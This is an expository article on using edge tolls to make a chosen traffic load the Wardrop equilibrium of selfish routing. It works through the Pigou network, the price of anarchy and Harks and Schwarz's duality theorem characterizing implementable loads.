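# Using edge tolls to make a chosen traffic pattern the equilibrium of selfish routing

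## The routing game, tolls and what it means to implement a target

A routing game models many users who each choose a path through a shared network whose links slow down as traffic on them grows. The standard example is drivers in a city, but the model also applies to data packets in a communication network. Each user cares only about their own delay, and the resulting traffic pattern is often worse for the group than one a central authority could design. The authority usually cannot assign routes, but it can put tolls on the links, and well-chosen tolls can make the pattern it wants one that users sustain by their own choices.

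The idea goes back to a short passage in Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) about carts that choose between two roads. Moving a few carts off the crowded road could greatly help those that stay and barely slow traffic on the other, so Pigou proposed a "rightly chosen" tax on the crowded road. The passage has no numbers. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, shows that Pigou meant it to support a mistaken claim about industries with diminishing returns, not to make a point about traffic. Knight (1924), in *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost*, developed the example into a proper model and argued that a private owner of the better road would charge the efficient toll unprompted. Pigou then dropped the example from later editions, and transport economists revived it only in the 1950s. Wardrop (1952), in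 *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, stated the principle that now defines equilibrium in a road network. The mathematics came from Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955), in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, a RAND report that Yale University Press published as a book in 1956. According to Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten were the first to formulate Wardrop's principle rigorously as an optimization problem, and they also proposed "efficiency tolls" for congested roads.

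### The network and its users

The network is a directed graph, which is a set of nodes with one-way edges between them. Traffic comes in *commodities*, each consisting of an origin, a destination and the amount of traffic that must travel from one to the other. Every edge $e$ has a *latency function* $\ell_e$, where $\ell_e(x)$ is the delay on the edge when it carries $x$ units of traffic. Delays are never negative, change continuously with traffic and do not fall as traffic grows. A *flow* divides each commodity's traffic among the paths from its origin to its destination. The *load* $f_e$ on edge $e$ is the total traffic on all paths that use it. The delay along a path is the sum of the delays on its edges.

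A network with two nodes and two parallel roads illustrates much of the theory. The literature calls it the Pigou network, although the numbers came later. One unit of traffic has to cross. The slow road takes 1 unit of time however many people use it. The fast road takes time $x$ when its load is $x$, so it takes almost no time when it is nearly empty and 1 unit when everybody uses it.

Each user controls a negligible amount of traffic, so one person's change of route does not change any delay. Game theorists call such a game *nonatomic*. Beckmann and McGuire (1955), in *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, acknowledged that this assumption excludes cases such as a large trucking company near its own terminal or an army on the move.

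### Wardrop equilibrium and the Beckmann potential

A flow is a *Wardrop equilibrium* if every path that a commodity uses costs its users no more than any other path open to them. *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) quotes Wardrop's condition that journey times "on all the routes actually used are equal", with longer times on the unused ones. Beckmann and McGuire thought of equilibrium as consistency between traffic and drivers' choices. Suppose a road carries 600 vehicles an hour at 30 miles an hour. If 700 drivers an hour would choose it at that speed, more of them arrive and the speed drops. This traffic can last only if exactly 600 drivers an hour would choose the road at 30 miles an hour.

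In the Pigou network everybody takes the fast road. As long as anyone is on the slow road, the fast road's delay is less than 1, so people on the slow road gain by switching. They stop gaining only when the fast road's load, and hence its delay, reaches 1.

Does every network have such a flow? The standard proof goes through a quantity now known as the *Beckmann potential*:

$$\Phi(f)=\sum_e \int_0^{f_e}\ell_e(x)\,dx .$$

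Moving a tiny amount $\delta$ of one commodity's traffic from path $P$ to path $Q$ raises the load by $\delta$ on edges only in $Q$ and lowers it by $\delta$ on edges only in $P$. This changes $\Phi$ by roughly $\delta$ times the difference between the delays, $Q$'s minus $P$'s. At a flow that minimizes $\Phi$, no such move can lower it, so no used path can be slower than an alternative, which is Wardrop's condition. The converse holds because each integral is a convex function of its load, and every local minimum of a convex function is global. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, give the full argument that equilibria are precisely the flows that minimize $\Phi$, and that at least one exists because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set attains its minimum.

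The potential $\Phi$ turns the problem of finding an equilibrium among many separate decisions into one convex optimization problem, which a computer can solve efficiently. No user is trying to minimize $\Phi$, and it has no obvious meaning as a social cost. In the Pigou network, with load $x$ on the fast road, the potential is $x^2/2+(1-x)$. Its slope, $x-1$, is negative until $x$ reaches 1, so the minimum is at $x=1$, the same equilibrium as before.

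By the same argument, the equilibrium load is unique if all latency functions strictly increase, because the potential is then strictly convex in the loads. If some latency functions are constant over an interval, there may be several equilibrium loads, but Correa and Stier-Moses note that the delay on each edge is the same in all of them.

Whether a flow is an equilibrium depends only on its edge loads. *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2005) states for a single commodity that two flows with equal loads are either both equilibria or both not, and a short argument covers any number of commodities. Suppose two flows have equal loads and one is an equilibrium. Their delays are equal on every edge, so their total travel times are equal too. Every user in the equilibrium is on a shortest path, so that total is the least possible at those delays. The other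 flow has the same total, so none of its users can be on a longer path. A target for tolls is therefore a load, one number per edge. A target specified route by route would also be unwieldy, since IMA's *Network Models of Route Choice* cites practical networks with some ten thousand nodes and links and about a billion routes in use.

### What selfish routing costs

The usual measure of social cost is *total latency*, the sum over edges of load times delay, $C(f)=\sum_e f_e\,\ell_e(f_e)$. In the Pigou network it equals $x^2+(1-x)$, which is 1 at the equilibrium, $x=1$. The flow that minimizes total latency is called the *optimum*. Here it has $x=1/2$ and a total latency of $3/4$. Half the users cross in time $1/2$ and the other half in time 1, so half of them are better off than at equilibrium and nobody is worse off. Without intervention, users do not settle at the optimum, because each person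 on the slow road could halve their travel time by switching roads.

The *price of anarchy*, a term that Roughgarden and Tardos credit to Christos Papadimitriou, is the worst ratio of total latency at equilibrium to total latency at the optimum. In the Pigou network, the ratio is $1/(3/4)=4/3$. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the ratio is at most $4/3$ in every network with linear latency functions, meaning $\ell_e(x)=a_ex+b_e$ with nonnegative coefficients, regardless of the network's size or number of commodities.

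Correa and Stier-Moses give a short proof. Let $f$ be an equilibrium and $f^*$ an optimum, and freeze all delays at their equilibrium values. Everyone in $f$ is on a shortest path at those delays, so rerouting the traffic as in $f^*$ cannot reduce the total:

$$C(f)\le\sum_e \ell_e(f_e)\,f^*_e .$$

The right-hand side uses the delays under $f$ instead of $f^*$, so on edge $e$ it exceeds the contribution to $C(f^*)$ by $a_e f^*_e(f_e-f^*_e)$. This is at most $a_ef_e^2/4$, which is at most a quarter of the edge's contribution to $C(f)$. Summing over edges gives $C(f)\le C(f^*)+\tfrac14C(f)$, and rearranging gives $C(f)\le\tfrac43C(f^*)$.

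The bound depends on the latency functions being linear. If the fast road takes time $x^p$ instead of $x$, the equilibrium still puts everyone on it, for a total travel time of 1. The optimum keeps a few people off it, which for large $p$ cuts everyone else's travel time to nearly zero. With $p=4$ the ratio is about 2.15, and Roughgarden and Tardos show that it grows without limit as $p$ rises. An authority has the most to gain when latency functions are steep, as they are for roads close to capacity.

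### Adding tolls

A *toll* $\tau_e$ is a fixed charge for using edge $e$. It is the same for every user and does not depend on the load. Users compare paths by delay plus toll, and an equilibrium of the tolled game is a flow in which every used path minimizes this sum. The toll adds a constant to the edge's latency function, so the potential gains the term $\sum_e\tau_ef_e$ and the proof that an equilibrium exists works unchanged.

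Put a toll of $0.5$ on the fast road of the Pigou network. Using it now costs $x+0.5$, against 1 on the slow road, and the two are equal at $x=0.5$. That is the optimum. (The toll also equals the load times the slope of the latency function there, which makes it an instance of the *marginal-cost toll*.)

The users are no better off yet. Someone on the slow road has a travel time of 1, and someone on the fast road has a travel time of $0.5$ and pays a toll of $0.5$, so everyone still bears a total cost of 1, as they did without the toll. Total latency falls by $0.25$, which equals the revenue the authority collects. Whether the toll helps anyone depends on where that money goes. For this reason, Cole and colleagues distinguish total latency from users' cost including tolls, and regard total latency as the right measure only if the authority can return the revenue to users, directly or indirectly.

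The same arithmetic applies to Knight's private owner, who must charge $1-t$ to let a load of $t$ onto the fast road and so earns $t(1-t)$. Revenue peaks at $t=1/2$, so a profit-seeking owner picks the efficient toll. This result depends on the slow road being free and never congested, which determines how much drivers will pay to avoid it, so it doesn't show that private tolls are efficient in general.

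The formula $1-t$ also shows that tolls can implement targets other than the optimum. For any load $t$ above 0 and up to 1, a toll of $1-t$ makes the fast road cost 1 at that load, so $t$ is the equilibrium. Any toll of 1 or more empties the road. Only the difference between the two roads' tolls affects traffic, because demand is fixed and everyone must take one of the roads. Adding $0.2$ to both tolls makes everyone pay more but doesn't change their routes.

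An authority may well want a traffic pattern other than the optimum. In *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions*, Bhaskar, Ligett and colleagues (2014) mention goals that total latency doesn't measure: keeping every edge below some fraction of its capacity, reducing traffic near hospitals and schools, and limiting pollution. Suppose the fast road runs past a school and the authority will accept a load of at most $0.3$. A toll of $0.7$ achieves this, and total latency is then $0.79$, compared with $0.75$ at the optimum and $1$ without tolls. An authority that directs some of the vehicles can also influence traffic by routing those first and letting the others respond, which is called *Stackelberg routing*.

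Four simplifications stand behind these calculations, and they stay in force until one is expressly dropped.

- Demand is fixed. In reality, as Correa and Stier-Moses point out, a toll may send some drivers to the subway or persuade them to cancel the trip.
- The authority knows the latency functions. Planners in practice have to calibrate them from past traffic data.
- Tolls and delays share one unit, so that a toll of $0.5$ is exactly as unwelcome to everyone as half a unit of delay. Planners often convert money into time at an average rate for the population. Cole and colleagues, who make the assumption themselves, call it "obviously quite strong".
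- Every user is negligible.

The delay on an edge also depends on that edge's own load and no other, which is not quite true of streets that cross.

### Implementing a target

Tolls *implement* a target load if some equilibrium of the tolled game has that load. They *uniquely implement* it if every equilibrium does. Many papers use "enforce" or "induce", which can mean either. An authority with a target needs to know whether any tolls implement it, whether those tolls also allow equilibria with other loads, and whether users who keep revising their routes will reach the target. These questions are easier to answer for the Pigou network than for networks in general.

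Tolls cannot implement every feasible load. If a load includes needless detours over roads that take time, then under any tolls some user has another path with a lower total of travel time and tolls, so the load cannot be an equilibrium. A duality theorem in *Pricing in Resource Allocation Games Based on Lagrangean Duality and Convexification* (2019) distinguishes the loads that tolls can implement from those they cannot.

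If all latency functions strictly increase, as Bhaskar and colleagues assume, the equilibrium traffic pattern is unique. Otherwise it may not be. Suppose the fast road instead takes $1/2$ regardless of load, and the authority wants half the traffic on each road. A toll of $1/2$ on the fast road makes both roads cost 1, so users have no reason to leave an even split, but they have no reason to move to it either, because every other split is also an equilibrium. A lower toll sends everyone to the fast road and a higher one sends everyone to the slow road, so the toll of $1/2$ implements the target, but no toll implements it uniquely. With the toll of $1/2$, each user's delay and toll add up to 1 in every equilibrium, yet total latency can be anything from $1/2$, with everyone on the fast road, to 1, with everyone on the slow one.

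Traffic may not reach an equilibrium even when it is unique. Correa and Stier-Moses describe equilibrium as the steady state that follows a period in which travelers adjust their routes, and Beckmann and McGuire called an equilibrium stable if traffic returns to it after a small disturbance. Both descriptions depend on how people adjust. In the original Pigou network with its toll of $0.5$, suppose the load on the fast road is $0.7$ one morning. That road then costs $1.2$ and the slow one costs $1$, so some drivers have reason to switch. If a few of them switch each day, the load falls to $0.5$ and stays there. If instead everyone responds each morning to the previous day's costs, the fast road is empty on the second day, when it costs only $0.5$, and full on the third, when it costs $1.5$. All the traffic then keeps switching between the two roads and never settles at the target.

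## Testing whether tolls can implement the target: the duality theorem

Before computing tolls, an authority needs to know whether any tolls can implement its target load $u$. The test needs only the network, the demands, and the delay on each edge at its target load. *A Unified Framework for Pricing in Nonconvex Resource Allocation Games* (Harks and Schwarz, 2023) reduces the question to one optimization problem. When all users are negligible, that problem is a linear program (a linear objective under linear constraints), which standard software can solve even at large sizes. The article is the published version of the earlier *Pricing in Resource Allocation Games Based on Lagrangean Duality and Convexification*, and it covers markets and communication networks as well as roads.

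### Freezing the delays

An equilibrium is awkward to test for because delays depend on the routes people choose, and those choices depend on the delays. Choosing a target load $u$ removes this circularity, because the time on each edge $e$ is then fixed at $c_e=\ell_e(u_e)$. A flow with load $u$ is therefore an equilibrium under tolls $\tau$ exactly when everybody is on a path that is cheapest at the fixed edge costs $c_e+\tau_e$. Harks and Schwarz credit the untolled version of this observation to a 1971 paper by Dafermos.

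Fixing the delays at their values at $u$ is exact as long as every user is negligible, because a user who switches routes doesn't change them. The delay on an edge may depend on traffic on other edges, as it does where streets cross, because the calculation uses only its value at $u$. *Tolls for heterogeneous selfish users in multicommodity networks and generalized congestion games* (Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian, 2004) allows this dependence, and one of its examples is a wireless network in which neighboring links interfere with each other.

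### The master problem and its multipliers

With the delays frozen, consider the cheapest way to carry all the traffic without exceeding the target on any edge:

$$\min_g\ \sum_e c_e g_e\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_e\le u_e\ \text{ for every edge } e,\quad g\ \text{a feasible flow}.$$

Harks and Schwarz call this the *master problem*. If the target is feasible, a flow with load $u$ satisfies all the limits, and its cost $\sum_e c_eu_e$ is the target's total latency $C(u)$.

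Only the limits $g_e\le u_e$ connect one user's choice to another's. Lagrange's method removes them and puts charges in their place. For each edge, choose a number $\tau_e\ge 0$, called a *multiplier*, and add $\tau_e$ for every unit by which $g_e$ exceeds $u_e$, or subtract it for every unit by which $g_e$ falls short:

$$L(g,\tau)=\sum_e c_eg_e+\sum_e\tau_e(g_e-u_e)=\sum_e(c_e+\tau_e)\,g_e-\sum_e\tau_eu_e .$$

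The last sum does not depend on the flow. The sum before it is the total, over all users, of the delays and charges along their paths:

$$\sum_e(c_e+\tau_e)\,g_e=\sum_i\sum_{P}g^i_P\sum_{e\in P}(c_e+\tau_e),$$

where $g^i_P$ is the amount of commodity $i$'s traffic on path $P$. No constraint now links one user's path to another's, so the problem of minimizing $L$ splits into one small problem per user: find the cheapest path at edge costs $c_e+\tau_e$. That is exactly the problem a driver faces when edge $e$ has a toll of $\tau_e$. The multipliers began as a device for handling constraints, and they act on users as tolls.

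Write $d_i$ for the amount of traffic in commodity $i$ and $\kappa_i(\tau)$ for the cost of its cheapest path, toll included. The minimum of $L$ over all feasible flows is then

$$q(\tau)=\sum_i d_i\,\kappa_i(\tau)-\sum_e\tau_eu_e .$$

The first sum is the users' total cost if all of them took cheapest paths, and the second is the toll revenue at the target load. The *dual problem* is to find the $\tau\ge0$ that maximizes $q(\tau)$. Harks and Schwarz trace this way of splitting a problem to Dantzig and Wolfe, who used it in 1960 to break large linear programs into smaller ones.

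### The theorem and its proof

For every feasible flow $g$ that respects the limits and every $\tau\ge0$,

$$q(\tau)\ \le\ L(g,\tau)\ \le\ \sum_e c_eg_e .$$

The first inequality holds because $q(\tau)$ is the minimum of $L$ over all flows. The second holds because no term $\tau_e(g_e-u_e)$ is positive. So no value of the dual problem can exceed any value of the master problem. If a pair $(g,\tau)$ makes the two ends equal, it has *zero duality gap*, so $g$ solves the master problem and $\tau$ solves the dual.

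Harks and Schwarz's Theorem 2.3, stated for routing, is this: *tolls $\tau$ and a flow $g$ implement $u$ if and only if the pair $(g,\tau)$ has zero duality gap and the load of $g$ equals $u$.*

The proof consists of working out when each inequality in the chain is an equality. The first is an equality exactly when every user in $g$ is on a cheapest path at costs $c_e+\tau_e$. The second is an equality exactly when $\tau_e(u_e-g_e)=0$ on every edge. This condition, called *complementary slackness*, means that an edge carrying less than its limit has a multiplier of zero.

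Suppose first that $g$ has load $u$ and is an equilibrium under the tolls $\tau$. The actual delays then equal the frozen ones, so everyone is on a cheapest path and the first inequality is an equality. Complementary slackness holds because $g_e=u_e$ on every edge, so the second inequality is also an equality and the gap is zero.

Suppose that the gap is zero and that $g$ has load $u$. Then the two ends of the chain are equal, so equality holds throughout, and every user is on a cheapest path at costs $c_e+\tau_e$. Since the load is $u$, the $c_e$ are the true delays, so $g$ is an equilibrium of the tolled game, which completes the proof.

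According to Harks and Schwarz, this second direction was well known. It is also the useful one for computing tolls, because solving the dual problem gives them. The first direction can rule targets out, because no tolls implement $u$ if some flow within the limits costs less than $C(u)$ at the frozen delays. Harks and Schwarz compare the first direction to the first welfare theorem of economics, by which every equilibrium with prices maximizes social welfare, although their condition is somewhat stronger.

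A load that tolls can implement can still be a poor choice, because the theorem guarantees efficiency only with delays frozen at their values under that load. The untolled equilibrium of the Pigou network passes the test with zero tolls, even though its total latency is a third higher than the optimum's. Both roads have a delay of 1 at that load, so the master problem has the value 1, which equals $C(u)$. Moving half the drivers to the slow road would save time only by reducing the fast road's delay, and the test leaves out that effect because it freezes the delays.

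The proof requires only that each player's cost depend on that player's own choice and on the fixed vector $u$, so it does not depend on roads or linear costs. In other settings, the hard part is showing that the gap can be closed, which is sometimes impossible when players cannot divide their traffic. In *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows*, Graf, Harks and Schwarz (2026) prove a counterpart of the theorem, with infinitely many variables, for traffic that varies over the day.

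### Every minimal load can be implemented

A feasible load is *minimal* if every other feasible load is higher on at least one edge. Fleischer and colleagues introduced this notion to describe the loads that tolls can implement, and the result follows from the duality theorem in a few lines.

Let $u$ be minimal. The master problem is a linear program because the frozen delays are constants and users can split in any proportion among paths. It has an optimal solution because $u$ meets the limits and the objective cannot fall below zero. Its duality gap is therefore zero, so there are an optimal flow $g$ and optimal multipliers $\tau$ with equal objective values. The load of $g$ is at most $u$ on every edge, so it equals $u$ because $u$ is minimal. By Theorem 2.3, the multipliers are tolls that implement $u$.

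If all delays at the target are positive, the converse also holds, so the implementable loads are exactly the minimal ones. If $u$ is not minimal, some feasible load lies below it and gives the master problem a strictly smaller objective value at the frozen delays, so no flow with load $u$ can solve that problem.

Fleischer and colleagues proved the result with this kind of linear programming argument. Their proof also covers users who value their time differently, which changes the dual. According to Fotakis and Spirakis's *Cost-Balancing Tolls for Atomic Network Congestion Games* (2008), Karakostas and Kolliopoulos independently proved the result for total latency in *Edge Pricing of Multicommodity Networks for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* (2004). Harks and Schwarz's version lets each commodity have its own delay on each edge, so trucks and cars can take different times on the same road.

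An authority rarely has to check minimality by hand. Harks and Schwarz point out that a load is minimal exactly when it minimizes some function that strictly increases in the load on every edge. A minimizer of such a function must be minimal, because if another feasible load were lower on some edge and higher on none, the function would be lower at that load. Conversely, a minimal load $u$ minimizes a function that rises very slowly in each edge's load up to $u_e$ and then jumps. Total latency is strictly increasing whenever delays are positive, so the load that minimizes it is minimal and tolls can implement it. The same is true of the load with the least total emissions if every extra vehicle on any edge adds some. The longest delay in the network is only nondecreasing, so some of its minimizers may contain needless traffic, but removing that traffic leaves a minimal load that is just as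 good.

Jalota, Solovey and colleagues (2021) choose a target of this kind in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment*. The optimum can be unfair. In the Pigou network, drivers on the slow road take twice as long as those on the fast one. Jalota and colleagues minimize a mixture of total latency and the Beckmann potential. The untolled equilibrium, where everyone with the same trip takes equally long, minimizes the Beckmann potential. With equal weights, the minimizer of the mixture puts $2/3$ of the Pigou traffic on the fast road. The slow trip takes $1.5$ times as long as the fast one, and total latency is $7/9$, or about $0.78$, compared with $0.75$ at the optimum. A toll of $1/3$ on the fast road implements this split. In experiments on real road networks, they could halve the unfairness while adding at most 2% to total travel time.

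### Cycles that can and cannot be removed

A feasible load $u$ that is not minimal contains a cycle of edges that all carry traffic. Because $u$ is not minimal, there is a different feasible load $v\le u$. The demands fix the traffic leaving each node minus the traffic arriving, so this quantity is the same for $u$ and $v$. The difference $u-v$ is therefore a *circulation*, a nonnegative flow with equal amounts entering and leaving every node. A walk that starts on an edge where $u-v$ is positive can always continue along another such edge, and since there are finitely many nodes, it eventually revisits one and closes a cycle. Every edge of this cycle carries traffic in $u$ because $u\ge u-v>0$ there.

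On a network without directed cycles, every feasible load is minimal, so tolls can implement all of them. Examples include the Pigou network and a set of one-way approach roads on which every edge leads closer to the city center. Tolls can sustain even a very inefficient load on such a network, as long as the load meets the demand between each origin and destination.

Suppose a network with cycles has an origin $O$, a destination $D$ and two junctions $A$ and $B$. Roads lead from $O$ to both junctions and from both junctions to $D$, and one-way connectors run from $A$ to $B$ and from $B$ to $A$. The target sends half of one unit of traffic along $O\to A\to B\to D$ and the other half along $O\to B\to A\to D$. The two connectors form a cycle on which both edges carry a load of $0.5$, even though no driver goes all the way around it. If both groups skipped their connectors and went straight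 to $D$, the load on every other edge would stay the same.

Suppose that tolls implemented this target, and write $t_{AB}$ for the delay plus toll on the edge from $A$ to $B$, and so on. Drivers who arrive at $A$ and go on through $B$ must find that no dearer than going directly, so $t_{AB}+t_{BD}\le t_{AD}$. Drivers who arrive at $B$ and go on through $A$ give $t_{BA}+t_{AD}\le t_{BD}$. Adding the two inequalities leaves

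$$t_{AB}+t_{BA}\le 0 ,$$

which is impossible if the connectors take any time. The master problem detects the same thing. If every edge has a delay of 1 at the target, the target costs 3, while the flow that skips the connectors stays within the limits and costs 2.

Two exceptions follow from the inequality. If both connectors have zero delay at the target, the inequality holds with equality at zero tolls, and the target may be implementable. Harks and Schwarz therefore relax minimality to require only that the load cannot be lowered on edges with positive delay. The second exception arises when the authority can pay drivers as well as charge them. A payment on each connector equal to its delay offsets the detour's delay. In the master problem, allowing payments corresponds to requiring $g_e=u_e$ instead of $g_e\le u_e$, since the multiplier of an equation may have either sign. Every feasible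 load can then be implemented, whether or not it is minimal.

A cycle in the total load cannot always be removed. Suppose one unit of traffic travels from $A$ to $B$ and another from $B$ to $A$, with only one road in each direction. The two loaded edges form a cycle, but lowering either load would leave some traffic undelivered, so the load is minimal. Zero tolls implement it because nobody has another route.

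With a single commodity, a load is minimal if and only if it contains no cycle, because cancelling a cycle of traffic always leaves a valid flow from the same origin to the same destination. With several commodities, checking each one separately is not enough. Bhaskar and colleagues call a flow acyclic if no commodity's own traffic contains a cycle, but this condition is weaker than minimality. In the example with the junctions, suppose the drivers who arrive at $A$ come from one suburb and those who arrive at $B$ come from another, all bound for $D$. Neither suburb's traffic contains a cycle, yet the two groups still pass each other unnecessarily on the connectors, and the same two inequalities rule out any tolls.

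The master problem covers all these cases. An authority with a feasible target computes $C(u)$, solves the linear program and compares the two values. If they are equal, the target is implementable. If the program's value is lower and all delays are positive, the program's optimal load can replace the target. This load is no higher than the target on any edge, and it is minimal because a lower feasible load would give the program an even lower value. Tolls can therefore implement the replacement, but the authority must freeze the delays again at the new load before computing the tolls.

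### The Pigou target worked through

Take the optimum of the Pigou network as the target, with half a unit on each road. List the slow road first, so $u=(0.5,0.5)$. At this load the slow road takes 1 and the fast road takes $0.5$. The master problem is

$$\min\ g_s+0.5\,g_f\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_s+g_f=1,\quad 0\le g_s\le0.5,\quad 0\le g_f\le 0.5 .$$

The limits leave room for exactly one unit of traffic, so the only feasible flow is the target, at a cost of $0.5+0.25=0.75$. In the dual problem, $\kappa$ is the cost of the cheaper road:

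$$\max\ \kappa-0.5\,\tau_s-0.5\,\tau_f\quad\text{subject to}\quad \kappa\le1+\tau_s,\quad \kappa\le0.5+\tau_f,\quad \tau_s,\tau_f\ge0 .$$

Averaging the two constraints on $\kappa$ gives $\kappa\le0.75+0.5\tau_s+0.5\tau_f$, so the dual value cannot exceed $0.75$. It reaches $0.75$ exactly when both constraints hold with equality, which requires $\tau_f=\tau_s+0.5$. With no toll on the slow road, the solution is $\tau=(0,0.5)$ with $\kappa=1$. Both problems have the value $0.75$, so the gap is zero. This calculation gives the familiar toll of $0.5$ on the fast road using only two delays.

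The dual value for other tolls on the fast road, with none on the slow road, shows how the maximum picks out the right one:

| Toll on the fast road | Cost of the cheaper road | Revenue at the target | Dual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

At the frozen delays, users are willing to split only when the toll is $0.5$.

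In a larger network, the dual has one constraint for every path, and there may be billions of those. It can be written more compactly with a label $p^i_v$ for each commodity $i$ and node $v$, which stands for the cost of getting from the commodity's origin $s_i$ to $v$:

$$\max\ \sum_i d_i\,(p^i_{t_i}-p^i_{s_i})-\sum_e u_e\tau_e\quad\text{subject to}\quad p^i_w-p^i_v\le c_{vw}+\tau_{vw},\quad \tau\ge0,$$

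with one constraint for each commodity and each edge $v\to w$, and $t_i$ for the commodity's destination. A network with 1,000 edges and 50 commodities then needs 50,000 constraints, which is routine. Bhaskar and colleagues add that the program has a solution in rational numbers if the demands and frozen delays are rational, so exact tolls can be written down.

### Tolls as top-ups, and the half-ray of further tolls

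Harks and Schwarz's Theorem 5.4 gives another characterization of implementable loads when all users of an edge face the same positive cost on it. A feasible load $u$ is implementable if and only if there are positive edge weights $a_e$ such that $u$ minimizes $\sum_e a_ev_e$ over *all* feasible loads $v$, with no capacity limits on the edges.

If tolls $\tau$ implement $u$, then $u$ minimizes the sum with weights $a_e=c_e+\tau_e$, because everyone is on a cheapest path at these costs. Conversely, if $u$ minimizes the sum for some weights, it still does after all the weights are multiplied by the same positive number. The weights can therefore be made at least as large as the frozen delays, and then $\tau_e=a_e-c_e$ is a valid toll.

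This gives tolls without solving a linear program when the authority already knows which weights it wants to use. Suppose that each vehicle on edge $e$ emits a fixed amount $a_e$ and that the target load minimizes total emissions. Tolls of $d\,a_e-c_e$ implement it, where $d$ is large enough that no toll is negative. Each driver's travel time plus tolls is then proportional to the emissions from their trip.

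The same scaling turns one set of tolls into many. If $\tau$ implements $u$, so does every nonnegative vector of the form

$$\tilde\tau_e=d\,(c_e+\tau_e)-c_e .$$

This is Harks and Schwarz's Corollary 5.5. The new tolls multiply the full cost of every edge by $d$, so the cheapest paths remain the cheapest. As $d$ grows, the toll vectors trace out a half-ray, a line with one endpoint. For the Pigou target, the full cost of each road is 1, which gives tolls of $(d-1,\ d-0.5)$ for $d\ge1$. The half-ray starts at $(0,0.5)$ and passes through $(0.2,0.7)$ and $(1,1.5)$. In this example, scaling adds the same charge to both roads, but this isn't true in general. If one route has two edges and another has one, adding $0.2$ to every edge raises the first route's toll by $0.4$ and the second's by $0.2$, whereas scaling multiplies both routes' full costs by the same factor.

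Moving the other way along the half-ray lowers the tolls until one of them reaches zero. Any implementable load with positive delays therefore has valid tolls that are zero on at least one edge.

For the target $(0.5,0.5)$, the half-ray contains all the valid tolls, because the condition $\tau_f=\tau_s+0.5$ describes a line. Other targets can have valid tolls outside the half-ray. If the target is the untolled equilibrium, with everyone on the fast road, any tolls with $\tau_s\ge\tau_f$ work, and they fill a two-dimensional region. In general, the valid tolls are the optimal solutions of the dual linear program, so they form a polyhedron, a region with flat faces. Harks, Kleinert and colleagues (2015), in *Computing Network Tolls with Support Constraints*, credit Bergendorff, Hearn, Ramana, Larsson and Patriksson with describing this polyhedron when the target is the optimum. An authority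 can choose among the valid tolls to keep them low or to leave particular roads untolled.

### What "weakly enforceable" means

The term *weakly enforceable* may confuse readers of the original papers. Harks and Schwarz call a vector $u$ *enforceable* if prices implement it, and *weakly enforceable* if prices lead to a load of *at most* $u$, with a price of zero wherever the load is strictly below $u$. By the second part of Theorem 2.3, $u$ is weakly enforceable exactly when the duality gap is zero, whether or not the load reaches $u$. Complementary slackness must be established separately here, because it no longer follows from the load being equal to $u$. The earlier preprint used the clearer name "weakly enforceable with market clearing prices". Fotakis and Spirakis use the same term for something else.

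| Source | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Harks and Schwarz | enforceable | tolls implement the load |
| Harks and Schwarz | weakly enforceable | load at most $u$, and a zero price wherever it is below $u$ |
| Fotakis and Spirakis | weakly enforceable | tolls implement the load |
| Fotakis and Spirakis | strongly enforceable | tolls uniquely implement the load |

The distinction matters for roads because Harks and Schwarz's weaker notion keeps the delays frozen at $u$ even when the load is lower. Take $u=(1,1)$ in the Pigou network, which allows each road to carry everybody. The frozen delays are both 1, so an even split with zero tolls counts as weakly enforcing $u$. But the even split is not an equilibrium of the actual game, because the fast road's delay at that load is only $0.5$.

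The weaker notion works well if delays do not respond to load below a fixed capacity. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work in optimization, describes a traffic model in which each edge takes a constant time to cross until it is full, and then a queue forms. The multiplier of each edge's capacity limit equals the time drivers spend queueing there. If the authority charges that time as a toll, drivers keep the same routes and pay the toll instead of queueing. The survey notes that this requires a rate for converting money into time and a way to hold traffic exactly at capacity without a queue.

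### Supporting prices in markets and communication networks

Slack is natural in a market because a seller may be left with unsold goods. Suppose several buyers choose from a set of items, with one unit of each, and each buyer has a value for every bundle. A *Walrasian equilibrium* consists of prices and an allocation in which each buyer gets a bundle they like best at those prices and any unsold item has a price of zero. This is weak enforcement of the vector $u=(1,\dots,1)$, one unit of each item. The master problem is to allocate the items to maximize total value, and the multipliers are the item prices. Equilibrium prices exist if and only if the linear program that allows buyers to receive fractions of bundles has an optimal solution without fractions. Bikhchandani and Mamer proved this in 1997, and Harks and Schwarz recover it from their own theorem.

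An example with two items shows how prices can fail. One buyer values the pair at 3 and either item alone at nothing. The other buyer wants just one item, and values either at 2. The best allocation gives the pair to the first buyer, for a total value of 3. To keep the second buyer from wanting an item, each price must be at least 2, but then the pair costs at least 4 and the first buyer does not want it. No prices work because allowing fractions would raise the total value above 3. The first buyer could receive half of the pair and the second could receive half of each item, for a total of $1.5+2=3.5$.

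In a trading network, the same person can buy in one deal and sell in another. Harks and Schwarz count a purchase as $+1$ and a sale as $-1$, and set $u=0$. A load of zero on a potential trade then means both sides agree on whether it happens.

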